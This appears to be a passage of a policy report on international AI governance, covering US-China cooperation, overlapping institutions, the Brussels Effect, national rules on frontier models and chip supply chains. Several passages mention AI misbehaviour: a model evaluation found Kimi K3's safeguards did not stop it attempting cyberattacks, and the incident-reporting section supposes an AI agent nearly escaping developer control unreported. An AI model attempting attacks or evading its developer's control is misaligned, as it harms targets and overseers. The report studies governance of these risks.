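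The reasoning is partly psychological. Engineers and regulators who work on commercial systems often deal with their counterparts on the other side over specific problems, so they form a concrete picture of them. Security officials rarely meet their counterparts and infer their intentions from general ideas about the enemy. Trust among engineers therefore seldom spreads to those above them, while political leaders can damage commercial ties whenever they choose. Max calls the result "fragmented coexistence", in which shared commercial standards and an arms race continue together indefinitely.

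Some evidence suggests that American and Chinese experts cooperate on AI more readily than their governments do. In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that experts from the two countries readily collaborate on technical AI standards, whereas governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research on AI governance intensified while official policy cooperation broke down.

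The boundary between commercial and strategic goods can shift, though. Max points out that the American export controls of October 2022 turned advanced chips from ordinary commercial goods into strategic ones. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 briefly did much the same to two of Anthropic's commercial models. Frontier models are especially hard to classify because a model that can find flaws in its owner's software can also find them in an enemy's. As commercial AI becomes more capable, governments may treat more of it as strategic.

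Max's main historical parallel, taken from a 2020 study, is also weaker than it looks. The study covers the EU and Russia, which kept trading energy through years of political crisis. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, however, the EU gave up most of its Russian gas. Commercial cooperation can evidently last for years despite poor security relations, but not if they get bad enough.

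### Many rulebooks and different national stories

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats 2025 as the year when a single global framework stopped being a realistic goal, as the EU, China, American states and dozens of other governments were writing incompatible rules. It covers the use of AI rather than chips or data centres, and expects governance to take shape in the organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, banks and city governments. This is a good reason to doubt that one regime will emerge but a weak one to expect blocs, because dozens of rulebooks that differ by industry as well as by country would not amount to two camps.

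*How national narratives drive AI policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026), a review published in the MIT Science Policy Review in August, attributes the divergence between American, Chinese and European policy to national narratives. These are shared stories, rooted in history, about who a people are and what their government should do about technology. The Lowy Institute's *The real AI gap between China and the West* gives the example of China's national AI plan, which presents the technology as part of "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", whereas Western policy tends to start from the risks. If such stories drive policy, division could outlast any particular dispute, because governments can compromise over money more easily than over national identity.

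However, a country has more than one story about AI. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes a conflict in American debate between a safety story that requires cooperation with China and a race story that rules it out. American policy also moved sharply towards deregulation under the second Trump administration, too fast for a change in national identity to explain. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* finds that American and Chinese cities and regions are reaching similar answers to similar problems. Even Yang and colleagues recommend starting with narrow technical subjects where the powers need the same thing, so they too think that practical needs can sometimes prevail over national stories.

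### What would prove each argument wrong

These arguments all lead away from a single regime, but they make different predictions.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grieco | Washington and Beijing reject deals that help both if one would gain more; allies agree more easily | The United States accepts a deal that clearly narrows its lead |
| Snidal | Cooperation becomes easier as more countries reach the frontier | It stays just as hard with five or six comparable AI powers |
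| Drezner | Effective common rules appear only where the great powers' preferences overlap | Common rules work despite the opposition of a great power |
| Max | Shared rules grow for commercial AI but not for military AI | Rivals verify limits on military AI, or commercial cooperation collapses |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Rules for using AI remain fragmented | Most countries adopt compatible rules |
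| Yang and colleagues | Agreement stays narrow and technical while national stories differ | Broad agreement comes without any change in those stories |

A vague joint statement by the United States and China would be consistent with every row, so it would be weak evidence for any of them. A binding limit on military AI, with inspections, would be very hard to reconcile with Max's argument, but it would contradict Grieco's only if one side accepted a smaller gain than the other.

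## The case for overlapping regimes that are partly joined

Drezner and Max both expect rivals to cooperate on some AI issues and not on others. If they are right, governments will probably end up with a patchwork in which one group of countries tests models together, another coordinates its chip exports and a third signs a treaty on human rights. Political scientists call this a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them.

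### Why states build several institutions

Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of plant genetic resources, such as the seeds breeders use to develop new crops. Several agreements with conflicting rules covered these resources. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognised each country's rights over the plants on its territory, while the World Trade Organization (WTO) required its members to protect plant breeders' intellectual property. Nobody had the authority to settle the conflict. Every new agreement had to fit around the old ones, and a government that disliked the rules in one body could push for different rules in another.

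Keohane, whose earlier theory explains why states want regimes, applied the idea to climate change with Victor in 2011. They argued that states build one comprehensive regime when their interests are similar enough. On climate, governments wanted different things and doubted each other's promises, so they built many smaller institutions. Keohane and Victor saw some advantages in this, since willing countries can go ahead without waiting for the rest, and states can change one agreement without reopening the others.

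Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, made a similar forecast for AI in 2024 because they thought it raised too many different problems for one institution to handle. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents from bodies such as the UN and NATO, recommends cooperating in one domain at a time instead of agreeing on broad principles first.

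This prediction is almost too safe, because even two hostile blocs that met once a year at the United Nations would still form a regime complex. It is an alternative to the case for blocs only if important links cross the divide between the United States and China and some of those links oblige states to do something.

### What older institutions suggest

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international institutions to assess whether AI would be better off with one central body, which is a separate question from whether it will get one. They concluded that power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of combining strict rules with wide membership count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could count for or against it.

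The argument from power is that scattered institutions can work against each other for years. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the power to reconcile the ozone and climate rules, and governments took decades to correct the problem. The WTO is so much stronger than environmental bodies that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules.

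Taking part in a single body also takes fewer resources. There are hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings and reports, and countries with small ministries struggle most to keep up. AI agreements could create the same burden. Kenya already belongs to an international network of AI testing bodies and has signed the agreement for China's AI organisation, in addition to its work at the UN.

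But central bodies are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, nearly three times as long as ChatGPT has existed. Having more members makes negotiations slower. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cut theirs by 38%.

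Central bodies can also fail badly. A single institution gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and his co-authors cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. They argue that a regime complex would fail as badly only if all its parts failed at once. That is true of institutions that duplicate each other's work, but much less so if each one covers different countries, because a dangerous model released under the laxest rules can do harm everywhere.

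Strict rules and wide membership are hard to combine in an agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the United States could join without Senate approval. This weakened the rules for every country, and the United States later left anyway. Cihon and colleagues suggest that separate agreements on parts of the AI problem might attract great powers that would refuse a comprehensive one.

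Separate agreements make forum shopping easier, which mostly helps powerful countries. When developing countries wanted a UN trade body to deal with intellectual property, rich countries moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Weaker players have occasionally used the tactic too. Campaigners against landmines got their ban by leaving a slow UN forum and negotiating a new treaty elsewhere.

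Coordination is easiest to organise from the centre, but separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a central body. The WTO, for example, grew out of a general tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties. This took decades and involved a good deal of forum shopping and inaction.

Cihon and his co-authors worry most about a central body that works badly but survives, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation". They think governments might not start a better one while it exists, and that a public failure could put governments off trying again. They advised watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, help each other, and fill gaps as new problems appear.

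They also concede that the main obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case redesigning institutions would not remove it. For AI, this seems to understate the problem. The WTO had American support, but no proposal for a central AI body has the support of both Washington and Beijing.

### The bodies that exist

By December 2026 AI had the beginnings of a regime complex, though very little of it was binding.

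| Body | Members and status | United States and China | What it can require of a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten members; active since 2024 | United States only | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open since September 2024; no ratifications by August 2026 | The United States signed in 2024; China has not | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once in force |
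| UN scientific panel | Independent experts; created in August 2025 | Experts do not represent states | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members; first session in July 2026 | Both | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding members; China first to ratify, in November 2026 | China only | Annual contributions, once in force |

The Network does the most technical work. It followed an April 2024 agreement between the United Kingdom and the United States to develop safety tests together (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members dropped "safety" from the name. The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The Network completed its first guidance on best practice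 in July 2026. The guidance explains how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out the most that a model can do, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been open about the limits of this cooperation. In February, CAISI (2026) called the members' consensus "preliminary" and promised to keep advocating for American interests.

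The two institutes have gone further together than the Network as a whole. On 23 July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release the weights by 27 July. They tested how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. One test used 41 recent flaws in software that the Chrome browser runs on. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Another test used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI describes the results as preliminary because the model's hosting arrangements allowed only a selection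 of tests.

Neither institute had any power over Moonshot. The cooperation was between allies, on a rival's model, and even so it proved fragile. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had judged them secure. Anthropic stopped the institute from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski,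 2026) argues that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, whatever its alliances.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has the only treaty in the table with substantive rules about AI. Its parties would have to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights and address the risks from private companies, but the treaty does not cover national security. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. Fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Magliveras is no more hopeful about the UN bodies, which cannot make binding law and are not discussing a treaty.

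WAICO has grown faster, from 29 founding members in July 2026 to 38 members by November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report by China's state news agency. Its founding agreement covers only civilian AI and enters into force after three ratifications. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. If consensus fails, members can decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members are present. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. Magliveras thinks the organisation could eventually adopt binding principles without a new treaty, but for now its main tasks are to coordinate strategies and standards and help members get AI.

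Experts disagree about how much this matters. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China can make its approach to AI seem normal by training officials and setting standards, without replacing any existing forum. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, thinks the organization mostly groups together aid that China was already giving country by country. She thinks Chinese norms may spread more through cheap Chinese models than through documents.

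Membership in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is a poor guide to a country's allegiance, at least in Southeast Asia. Five members of the regional association ASEAN signed in Shanghai and five others, including Singapore and Vietnam, did not, though Vietnam signed two weeks later. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes the split to different development needs, regulatory priorities and technology partnerships.

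Some countries have ties to both sides, which is evidence against fully separate blocs. But the only forum that includes both the United States and China cannot impose requirements on them. Each body that tests models or coordinates standards includes at most one of the two.

### One test report for two regulators

Mutual recognition would be a more demanding link than any of these. In a hypothetical example, Canada and Japan, both members of the Network, each require developers to test whether a new model could carry out a cyberattack, and they agree to accept test results from each other's laboratories. A Canadian laboratory gives the model ten attempts at a 32-step simulated network like the one in the Kimi K3 assessment, then sends its report to both regulators.

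The developer saves the cost of a second test, and the regulators avoid some disagreements caused by chance. Suppose the model's true chance of getting through the whole network is 10% per attempt. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If Canada and Japan each made ten attempts separately, one could easily record a success and the other none, even with the same model and the same method.

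The arrangement can still fail at several points:

- The regulators may need answers to different questions. Canada might ask what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards, and Japan what the public version will do. The British and American testers switched off the safeguards on the American models, so their results would answer only Canada's question.
- They may draw different conclusions from the same answer. If the model reaches step 17 on average, and Canada's limit is 20 while Japan's is 15, it passes in Canada and fails in Japan. Accepting a test is a smaller commitment than accepting an approval.
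- The report may go out of date. The developer could update the model a month later or connect it to new tools. Singapore's institute has argued for thinking about how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them.
- The laboratory may have to keep secrets. Canada's institute favours openness about methods but would withhold details that could help an attacker. Japan would then have to take part of the report on trust.
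- The laboratory may not get the model at all, as the British institute found in 2026.

The Japanese regulator could also be blamed for relying on a foreign test. If the model later helped someone shut down a hospital in Osaka, the regulator would have to explain that decision.

Good drafting could solve some of these problems. The two governments could require tests with and without safeguards, and a new test after each major update. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls intentional overlap between countries' rules "regulatory interoperability", and mutual recognition depends on enough of it. Secrecy and access are harder problems because they depend on trust between governments. Canada and Japan might trust each other enough, but the United States and China probably would not.

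### Whether partial joining leads to more

The best argument that these links will grow is that governments need common measurements before they can set common limits. Two governments cannot agree to restrict models that reach step 20 of a simulated attack, for example, until they use the same simulation. The Network is developing the kind of methods that an inspection agency like Belfield's would need. Britain wants to build on such work. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. China has also invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, although many see it as a competitor to Pax Silica.

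So far, though, there are more links, but they are not much stronger. The Network still has its original ten members and issues only voluntary guidance. This may suit some governments, since a forum with no power to enforce its guidance lets them show voters that they are doing something.

The existing bodies also do poorly at filling gaps, the last of the three things Cihon and his co-authors proposed to watch. After the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the leading American companies had signed safety commitments at the White House a month earlier, but with no formal means of enforcement.

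Trade is only partly an encouraging precedent. Each round of tariff cuts created exporters who stood to gain from the next, so support for further cuts grew. Mutual recognition of AI tests could work the same way, because a company that sells in both Canada and Japan would rather pay for one test than two. Limits on what companies may train have no such natural lobby, since most of the benefit goes to the public and much of the cost falls on the companies. Partial joining is therefore more likely to spread from one testing rule to another than from testing rules to limits on training.

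## Whether shared markets make safety rules alike

A company that would rather pay for one test than two can follow its strictest market's rules in every country where it sells, without waiting for governments to accept each other's test results. If enough companies do this, one government's rules can spread abroad without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the Brussels Effect in 2012, because EU rules such as those on privacy and chemicals had spread this way.

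The Brussels effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, and de jure when other governments adopt rules like the EU's. The de facto effect can lead to new laws, because a company that already follows EU rules in its home country outside the EU has higher costs than local rivals that don't, and gains if its government makes everyone follow them. Governments may also copy an EU law because they think it is well written, because the EU promotes it in international bodies, or because trade with Europe depends on it.

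Siegmann and Anderljung applied this theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They noted that the lobbying route is common for American and Californian rules, but that researchers had shown it for only one EU regulation, a scheme for environmental management. The company leaders' plans of summer 2026 don't fit this route because they start in Washington.

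### When one standard is cheaper than two

A company facing a new EU rule has to decide whether to stay in the European market. If it stays, it also has to decide whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a separate version for other countries. The rule spreads only if the company stays and sells one version. Siegmann and Anderljung give five conditions that make this more likely:

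1. The EU market is large, and a few multinational companies serve it.
2. EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects. Otherwise there is nothing to spread.
3. EU regulators are competent. Clear rules cost less to follow, and customers may take compliance as a sign of quality.
4. Customers keep buying even if the rules make the product dearer or less capable.
5. Keeping two versions costs more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

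Frontier AI meets the first two conditions fairly well, because a handful of companies sell the same models to much of the world and the EU has the strictest general rules for them. The third condition is less certain. M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African research group, has warned that the AI Office has too few resources for its mandate. Most of the argument is about the fifth condition.

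Suppose a company has spent €50 million developing software that screens job applicants, which the AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The European Commission estimated that the draft Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, while a study it commissioned estimated up to 17%. At 10%, compliance costs the company €5 million. The other figures below are invented and given in millions of euros over the product's life.

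| Cost | One version worldwide | Two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Complying in the EU | 5 | 5 |
| Lost sales and extra work outside the EU | 1 | 0 |
| Building and maintaining a second version | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |

The company sells one version everywhere because extending the EU standard to other markets costs €1 million, while avoiding it there costs €3 million. If the rule required only documents, the company could leave them out elsewhere for €0.2 million. Selling two versions would then cost €5.2 million in total, less than selling one, so the company would apply the EU standard only in the EU.

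The €5 million does not affect that choice, because the company pays it either way, but it does affect whether the company stays in Europe. If the software would earn €7 million there before these costs, the company stays when the total is €6 million. At 17%, compliance costs €8.5 million, so the total for one version rises to €9.5 million and the company leaves. Stricter rules therefore spread further only until companies would rather give up the market.

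### Whether a model can follow two sets of rules

For AI models, the dispute is over whether compliance is divisible, meaning that a company can comply in one market without changing what it sells in others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is much more divisible than data protection compliance was. Under the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt how they collected, stored and processed personal data, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for everyone else. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the accompanying documents, such as risk assessments and disclosures. Maintaining two levels of compliance is cheap because the company has already paid to build the model.

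Iradukunda argued in October 2025 that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself throughout. Since customising a model for each market is costly, the Code should become the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it.

The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that the EU may eventually require changes to those models, and that this could shape practice worldwide if the requirements are specific enough early on. What matters is which measures a developer uses. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists several that would satisfy the Code, and they differ a good deal in how easily they stop at a border:

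- Filtering the training data changes the model's weights. A developer that wanted an unfiltered version for other markets would have to train a second model.
- Protecting the weights from theft is even harder to divide. A thief who copies them in California can use them in Europe.
- Staging access is easy to divide. The developer can open a model to everyone in the United States and to a few approved customers in the EU.
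- A Model Report, which the developer owes the AI Office before putting a model on the market, is a document for one regulator. But the tests behind it tell the company about the model it sells everywhere.

Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million to train, and removing dangerous biology papers from its training data to satisfy the EU's AI Office would lose $40 million in sales to laboratories outside the EU. No developer would spend another $500 million on a second model to save $40 million, so it would sell the same model everywhere. But if a $2 million filter on European users' requests would also satisfy the AI Office, the developer would install that instead and change nothing in other markets.

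The AI Office would have good reason to refuse such a filter, because someone in another country could still use the unfiltered version to attack Europe. Iradukunda is therefore probably right about security and cross-border dangers, and Christoph is probably right about disclosure and access. The word "throughout" is too strong, since the Code leaves companies some choice of measures.

A common reporting format can spread between countries if it avoids enough duplicate work. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests a standard summary of each evaluation, covering the version tested, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistics and the hazards. If five regulators each wanted their own $1 million report, a $2 million report that satisfied all five would save $3 million. Countries that import AI are the most likely to accept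 a shared report. Governments building AI industries may prefer their own tests, even at a higher price, because local evaluators gain experience from them. The format also has to be agreed soon, because companies without clear guidance design separate procedures for each jurisdiction, which become expensive to unify later.

The Code's legal status also limits its reach. Its safety chapter concerns only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that companies may decline to sign and show that they comply with the Act in another way. Schwab and colleagues point out that under the Act only harmonised technical standards create a presumption that a company complies, and none yet exists for general-purpose models.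 The OECD, however, describes following the Code as creating that presumption. The EU's 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give such a code general validity.

The Code's effect on practice outside Europe is difficult to measure because the leading developers were already testing for dangerous abilities before it existed. Even if the same safety test is used in California and Brussels, EU law may not be the reason.

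### Which forecasts have held

Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that multinational companies would apply EU rules worldwide to high-risk products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. Their forecast is still untested, because the EU has postponed most of the high-risk duties and companies have had little reason yet to choose between selling one version everywhere and making a separate one for the EU.

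They also thought legislators might add duties for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The EU did add them, so the debate has moved from hiring software to frontier developers.

In the United States, any EU influence was expected to reach the states, particularly California, well before federal law. California did pass a frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and Congress has passed nothing comparable. The forecast was therefore right that a state would act first, but the evidence that California borrowed from the EU is weaker. SB 53 has its own thresholds and categories, and California and the EU may have regulated the same thing because they had the same worry.

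They thought China was more likely than the United States to imitate the EU, because it had already drawn on EU laws about personal data, hazardous substances and genetically modified food. But they noted that China was already writing some AI rules of its own, so it had less to copy. That qualification has proved more important than the forecast, since China's rules for recommendation algorithms and generated content came before the EU's took effect.

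They considered a "Washington Effect" unlikely because American law would probably not be stricter than the EU's. They were right about American law, but looser rules can also influence other countries. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who feared falling behind a lightly regulated America and called for a pause. The EU later delayed part of its AI Act, though partly because the new Commission had taken office promising simpler regulation and more competitiveness. Still, competition for the same customers can make rules more alike by weakening the stricter set.

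Fewer countries have copied the AI Act than its supporters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws in a similar style, though their enforcement was doubtful, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting comparable frameworks. Chile's government produced a text close to the EU's, but two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to pass in that form. Academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

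Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (June 2022) predicted a limited Brussels Effect, which now looks closer to the truth. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) likewise finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media. Crum, in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), thinks the Act's influence abroad better fits experimentalist governance, in which governments try different ways of reaching broad common goals, compare the results and revise their rules. This could make their rules somewhat more alike, but through learning rather than market pressure.

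### What twenty jurisdictions have written

An August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues is the best evidence on how far other governments' rules have converged. It covers what they call AI middle powers, which host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers. These are the EU, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Schwab and colleagues chose them partly for regional spread and partly for the languages they could read, so the results don't describe the whole world.

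Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such systems. They found 101 documents, from statutes to national strategies and unpassed bills. They normally treated each relevant section as one provision and recorded its legal status, its wording and who had to obey it. They recorded 382 provisions, along with 205 absences, which are subjects on which a complete search found nothing. A language model helped to find and classify much of the material, a researcher checked each entry against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The survey leaves out defence and national security.

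The four areas follow the life of a model from the first risk assessment to the aftermath of an accident.

| Area | What it covers | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk assessment | Duties to assess dangers to a whole sector or society | Fewer than a quarter of provisions send the results to a named authority |
| Evaluation and verification | Testing models or checking claims about them | 136 provisions, six of them in binding law; 90 involve self-assessment |
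| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans, and ways of detecting breaches | 127 bans; 90 concern how people use AI and 24 what it can do |
| Serious incident reporting | Duties to notify someone after serious harm | 27 provisions; ten jurisdictions have none of their own |

Eleven jurisdictions have something in all four areas, counting France and Germany through EU law. Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 and Brazil 18, together 52% of the binding provisions, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Brazil's are less relevant to frontier developers than they may seem, because they are in criminal, judicial and electoral texts, including one on how the courts use AI. Brazil's general AI bill has been before the legislature for more than three years.

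According to the survey's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires AI developers to test their models, but its detailed findings count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a requirement. So at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have one. Only the EU legally requires developers to report serious incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

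Even the EU's and South Korea's rules do not cover the same models. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and also requires that the model be state of the art and meet a severity test. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but not South Korea's.

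Companies can face pressure to follow guidance even when it is not legally binding. A Japanese expert told researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Government purchasing can also work like a small Brussels Effect. Japan's procurement guideline of June 2026 asks suppliers for tests before release and again after major updates. If several large buyers asked for the same evidence, developers would have a commercial reason to produce it. But regulators and buyers mostly have this power over companies they already license or pay, which may not include foreign model developers.

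Some governments may hold off on writing AI safety rules because they expect the EU's rules to protect their people. Switzerland, which trades heavily with the EU, has only one document in the survey, and expert reviewers attributed this to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond EU borders. If they are right, companies' voluntary compliance with EU rules in other countries can discourage new laws there as well as encourage them. Swiss users would also lose their protection whenever a company found it cheaper to sell them a separate version that didn't comply.

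The survey does not test why the rules look alike. Many of the texts draw on the same few international documents, which could produce common vocabulary even without trade. The researchers also built their four areas from EU, OECD and G7 texts, so the EU was bound to score well. These limits affect the survey's account of who is ahead more than its main finding, a wide gap between what governments discuss and what they legally require.

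### What the EU, California and China ask of frontier developers

EU law requires the developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and carry out adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make a model misbehave. The delay to the high-risk rules did not suspend these duties, though models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

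California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who report dangers. A company that writes one thorough safety framework can probably use most of it in both California and the EU, although California relies mainly on disclosure, while the EU can also order changes.

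Incident reports are harder to share. In *Designing Escalation Criteria for International AI Incident Response* (2026), Gomez and colleagues found that California's SB 53 and EU law use different categories of harm, a finding Schwab and colleagues recount. SB 53's terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" have no direct counterparts in EU law. "Catastrophic risk" covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model gave one patient fatal medical advice, that could be a serious incident under EU law while falling far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

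The laws also share gaps. Gomez and colleagues found no mechanism for counting related incidents together when each is too small to report alone, no duty to report near misses, and no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. An AI agent that nearly escaped its developer's control five times might never appear in an official incident report. The EU's Code mentions near misses, but the developer judges whether one matters enough to report to the AI Office.

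China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, lists the loss of human control over AI as a risk, which is also one of the main worries of Western safety researchers. But the framework is guidance, unlike China's binding rules for public-facing services, and China's draft compute thresholds are part of its export controls.

Governments also agree much more easily on the name of a danger than on what to do about it. In their survey, Schwab and colleagues found four quite different approaches to loss of control, and a developer could satisfy one and fail another. Under ethics guidelines in the Emirates, AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously, while the Australian state of New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a working off switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's Code commits developers not to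 proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

Shared markets have probably helped to standardise the documents and tests that a few large developers produce, but they have done little to make governments impose the same binding duties. The effect of shared markets is weakest between the United States and China, because it depends on companies selling the same product in both countries. Siegmann and Anderljung noted in 2022 that companies often make separate products for China, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there at all. American and Chinese practices are more likely to converge in Europe, where developers from both countries compete for the same customers and the AI Office can demand the same tests from both.

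## How compute supply chains differ from ordinary trade

The Brussels Effect works because companies want customers. In the market for advanced AI chips, suppliers hold most of the power. Buyers want more chips than the industry can make, few companies can make them, and a government with authority over one of those companies can decide which countries get to buy.

### From design software to rented computing

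Seven steps lead from a chip's design to a customer who uses it. For most of these steps, a country that lost its supplier would need years to find or build another.

1. Design. Engineers lay out billions of transistors with specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. China has tried for over a decade to end its reliance on foreign chip technology, including this software, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*.
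2. Lithography. A machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.
3. Fabrication. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race*, and most of those come from one company, TSMC. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into the same area, and Epoch expects that gap to last through 2030. The United States has no full substitute either. TSMC has a factory running in Arizona, but *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* sees "a long road ahead" before American production could replace Taiwan's.
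4. Memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Chinese HBM is two generations behind. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028.
5. Packaging. A factory mounts processors and memory side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC leads here too, and plans packages in 2028 about two and a half times as large as those of 2026. Huawei is relying on larger packages for much of its own progress, but one faulty assembly can waste every expensive part inside.
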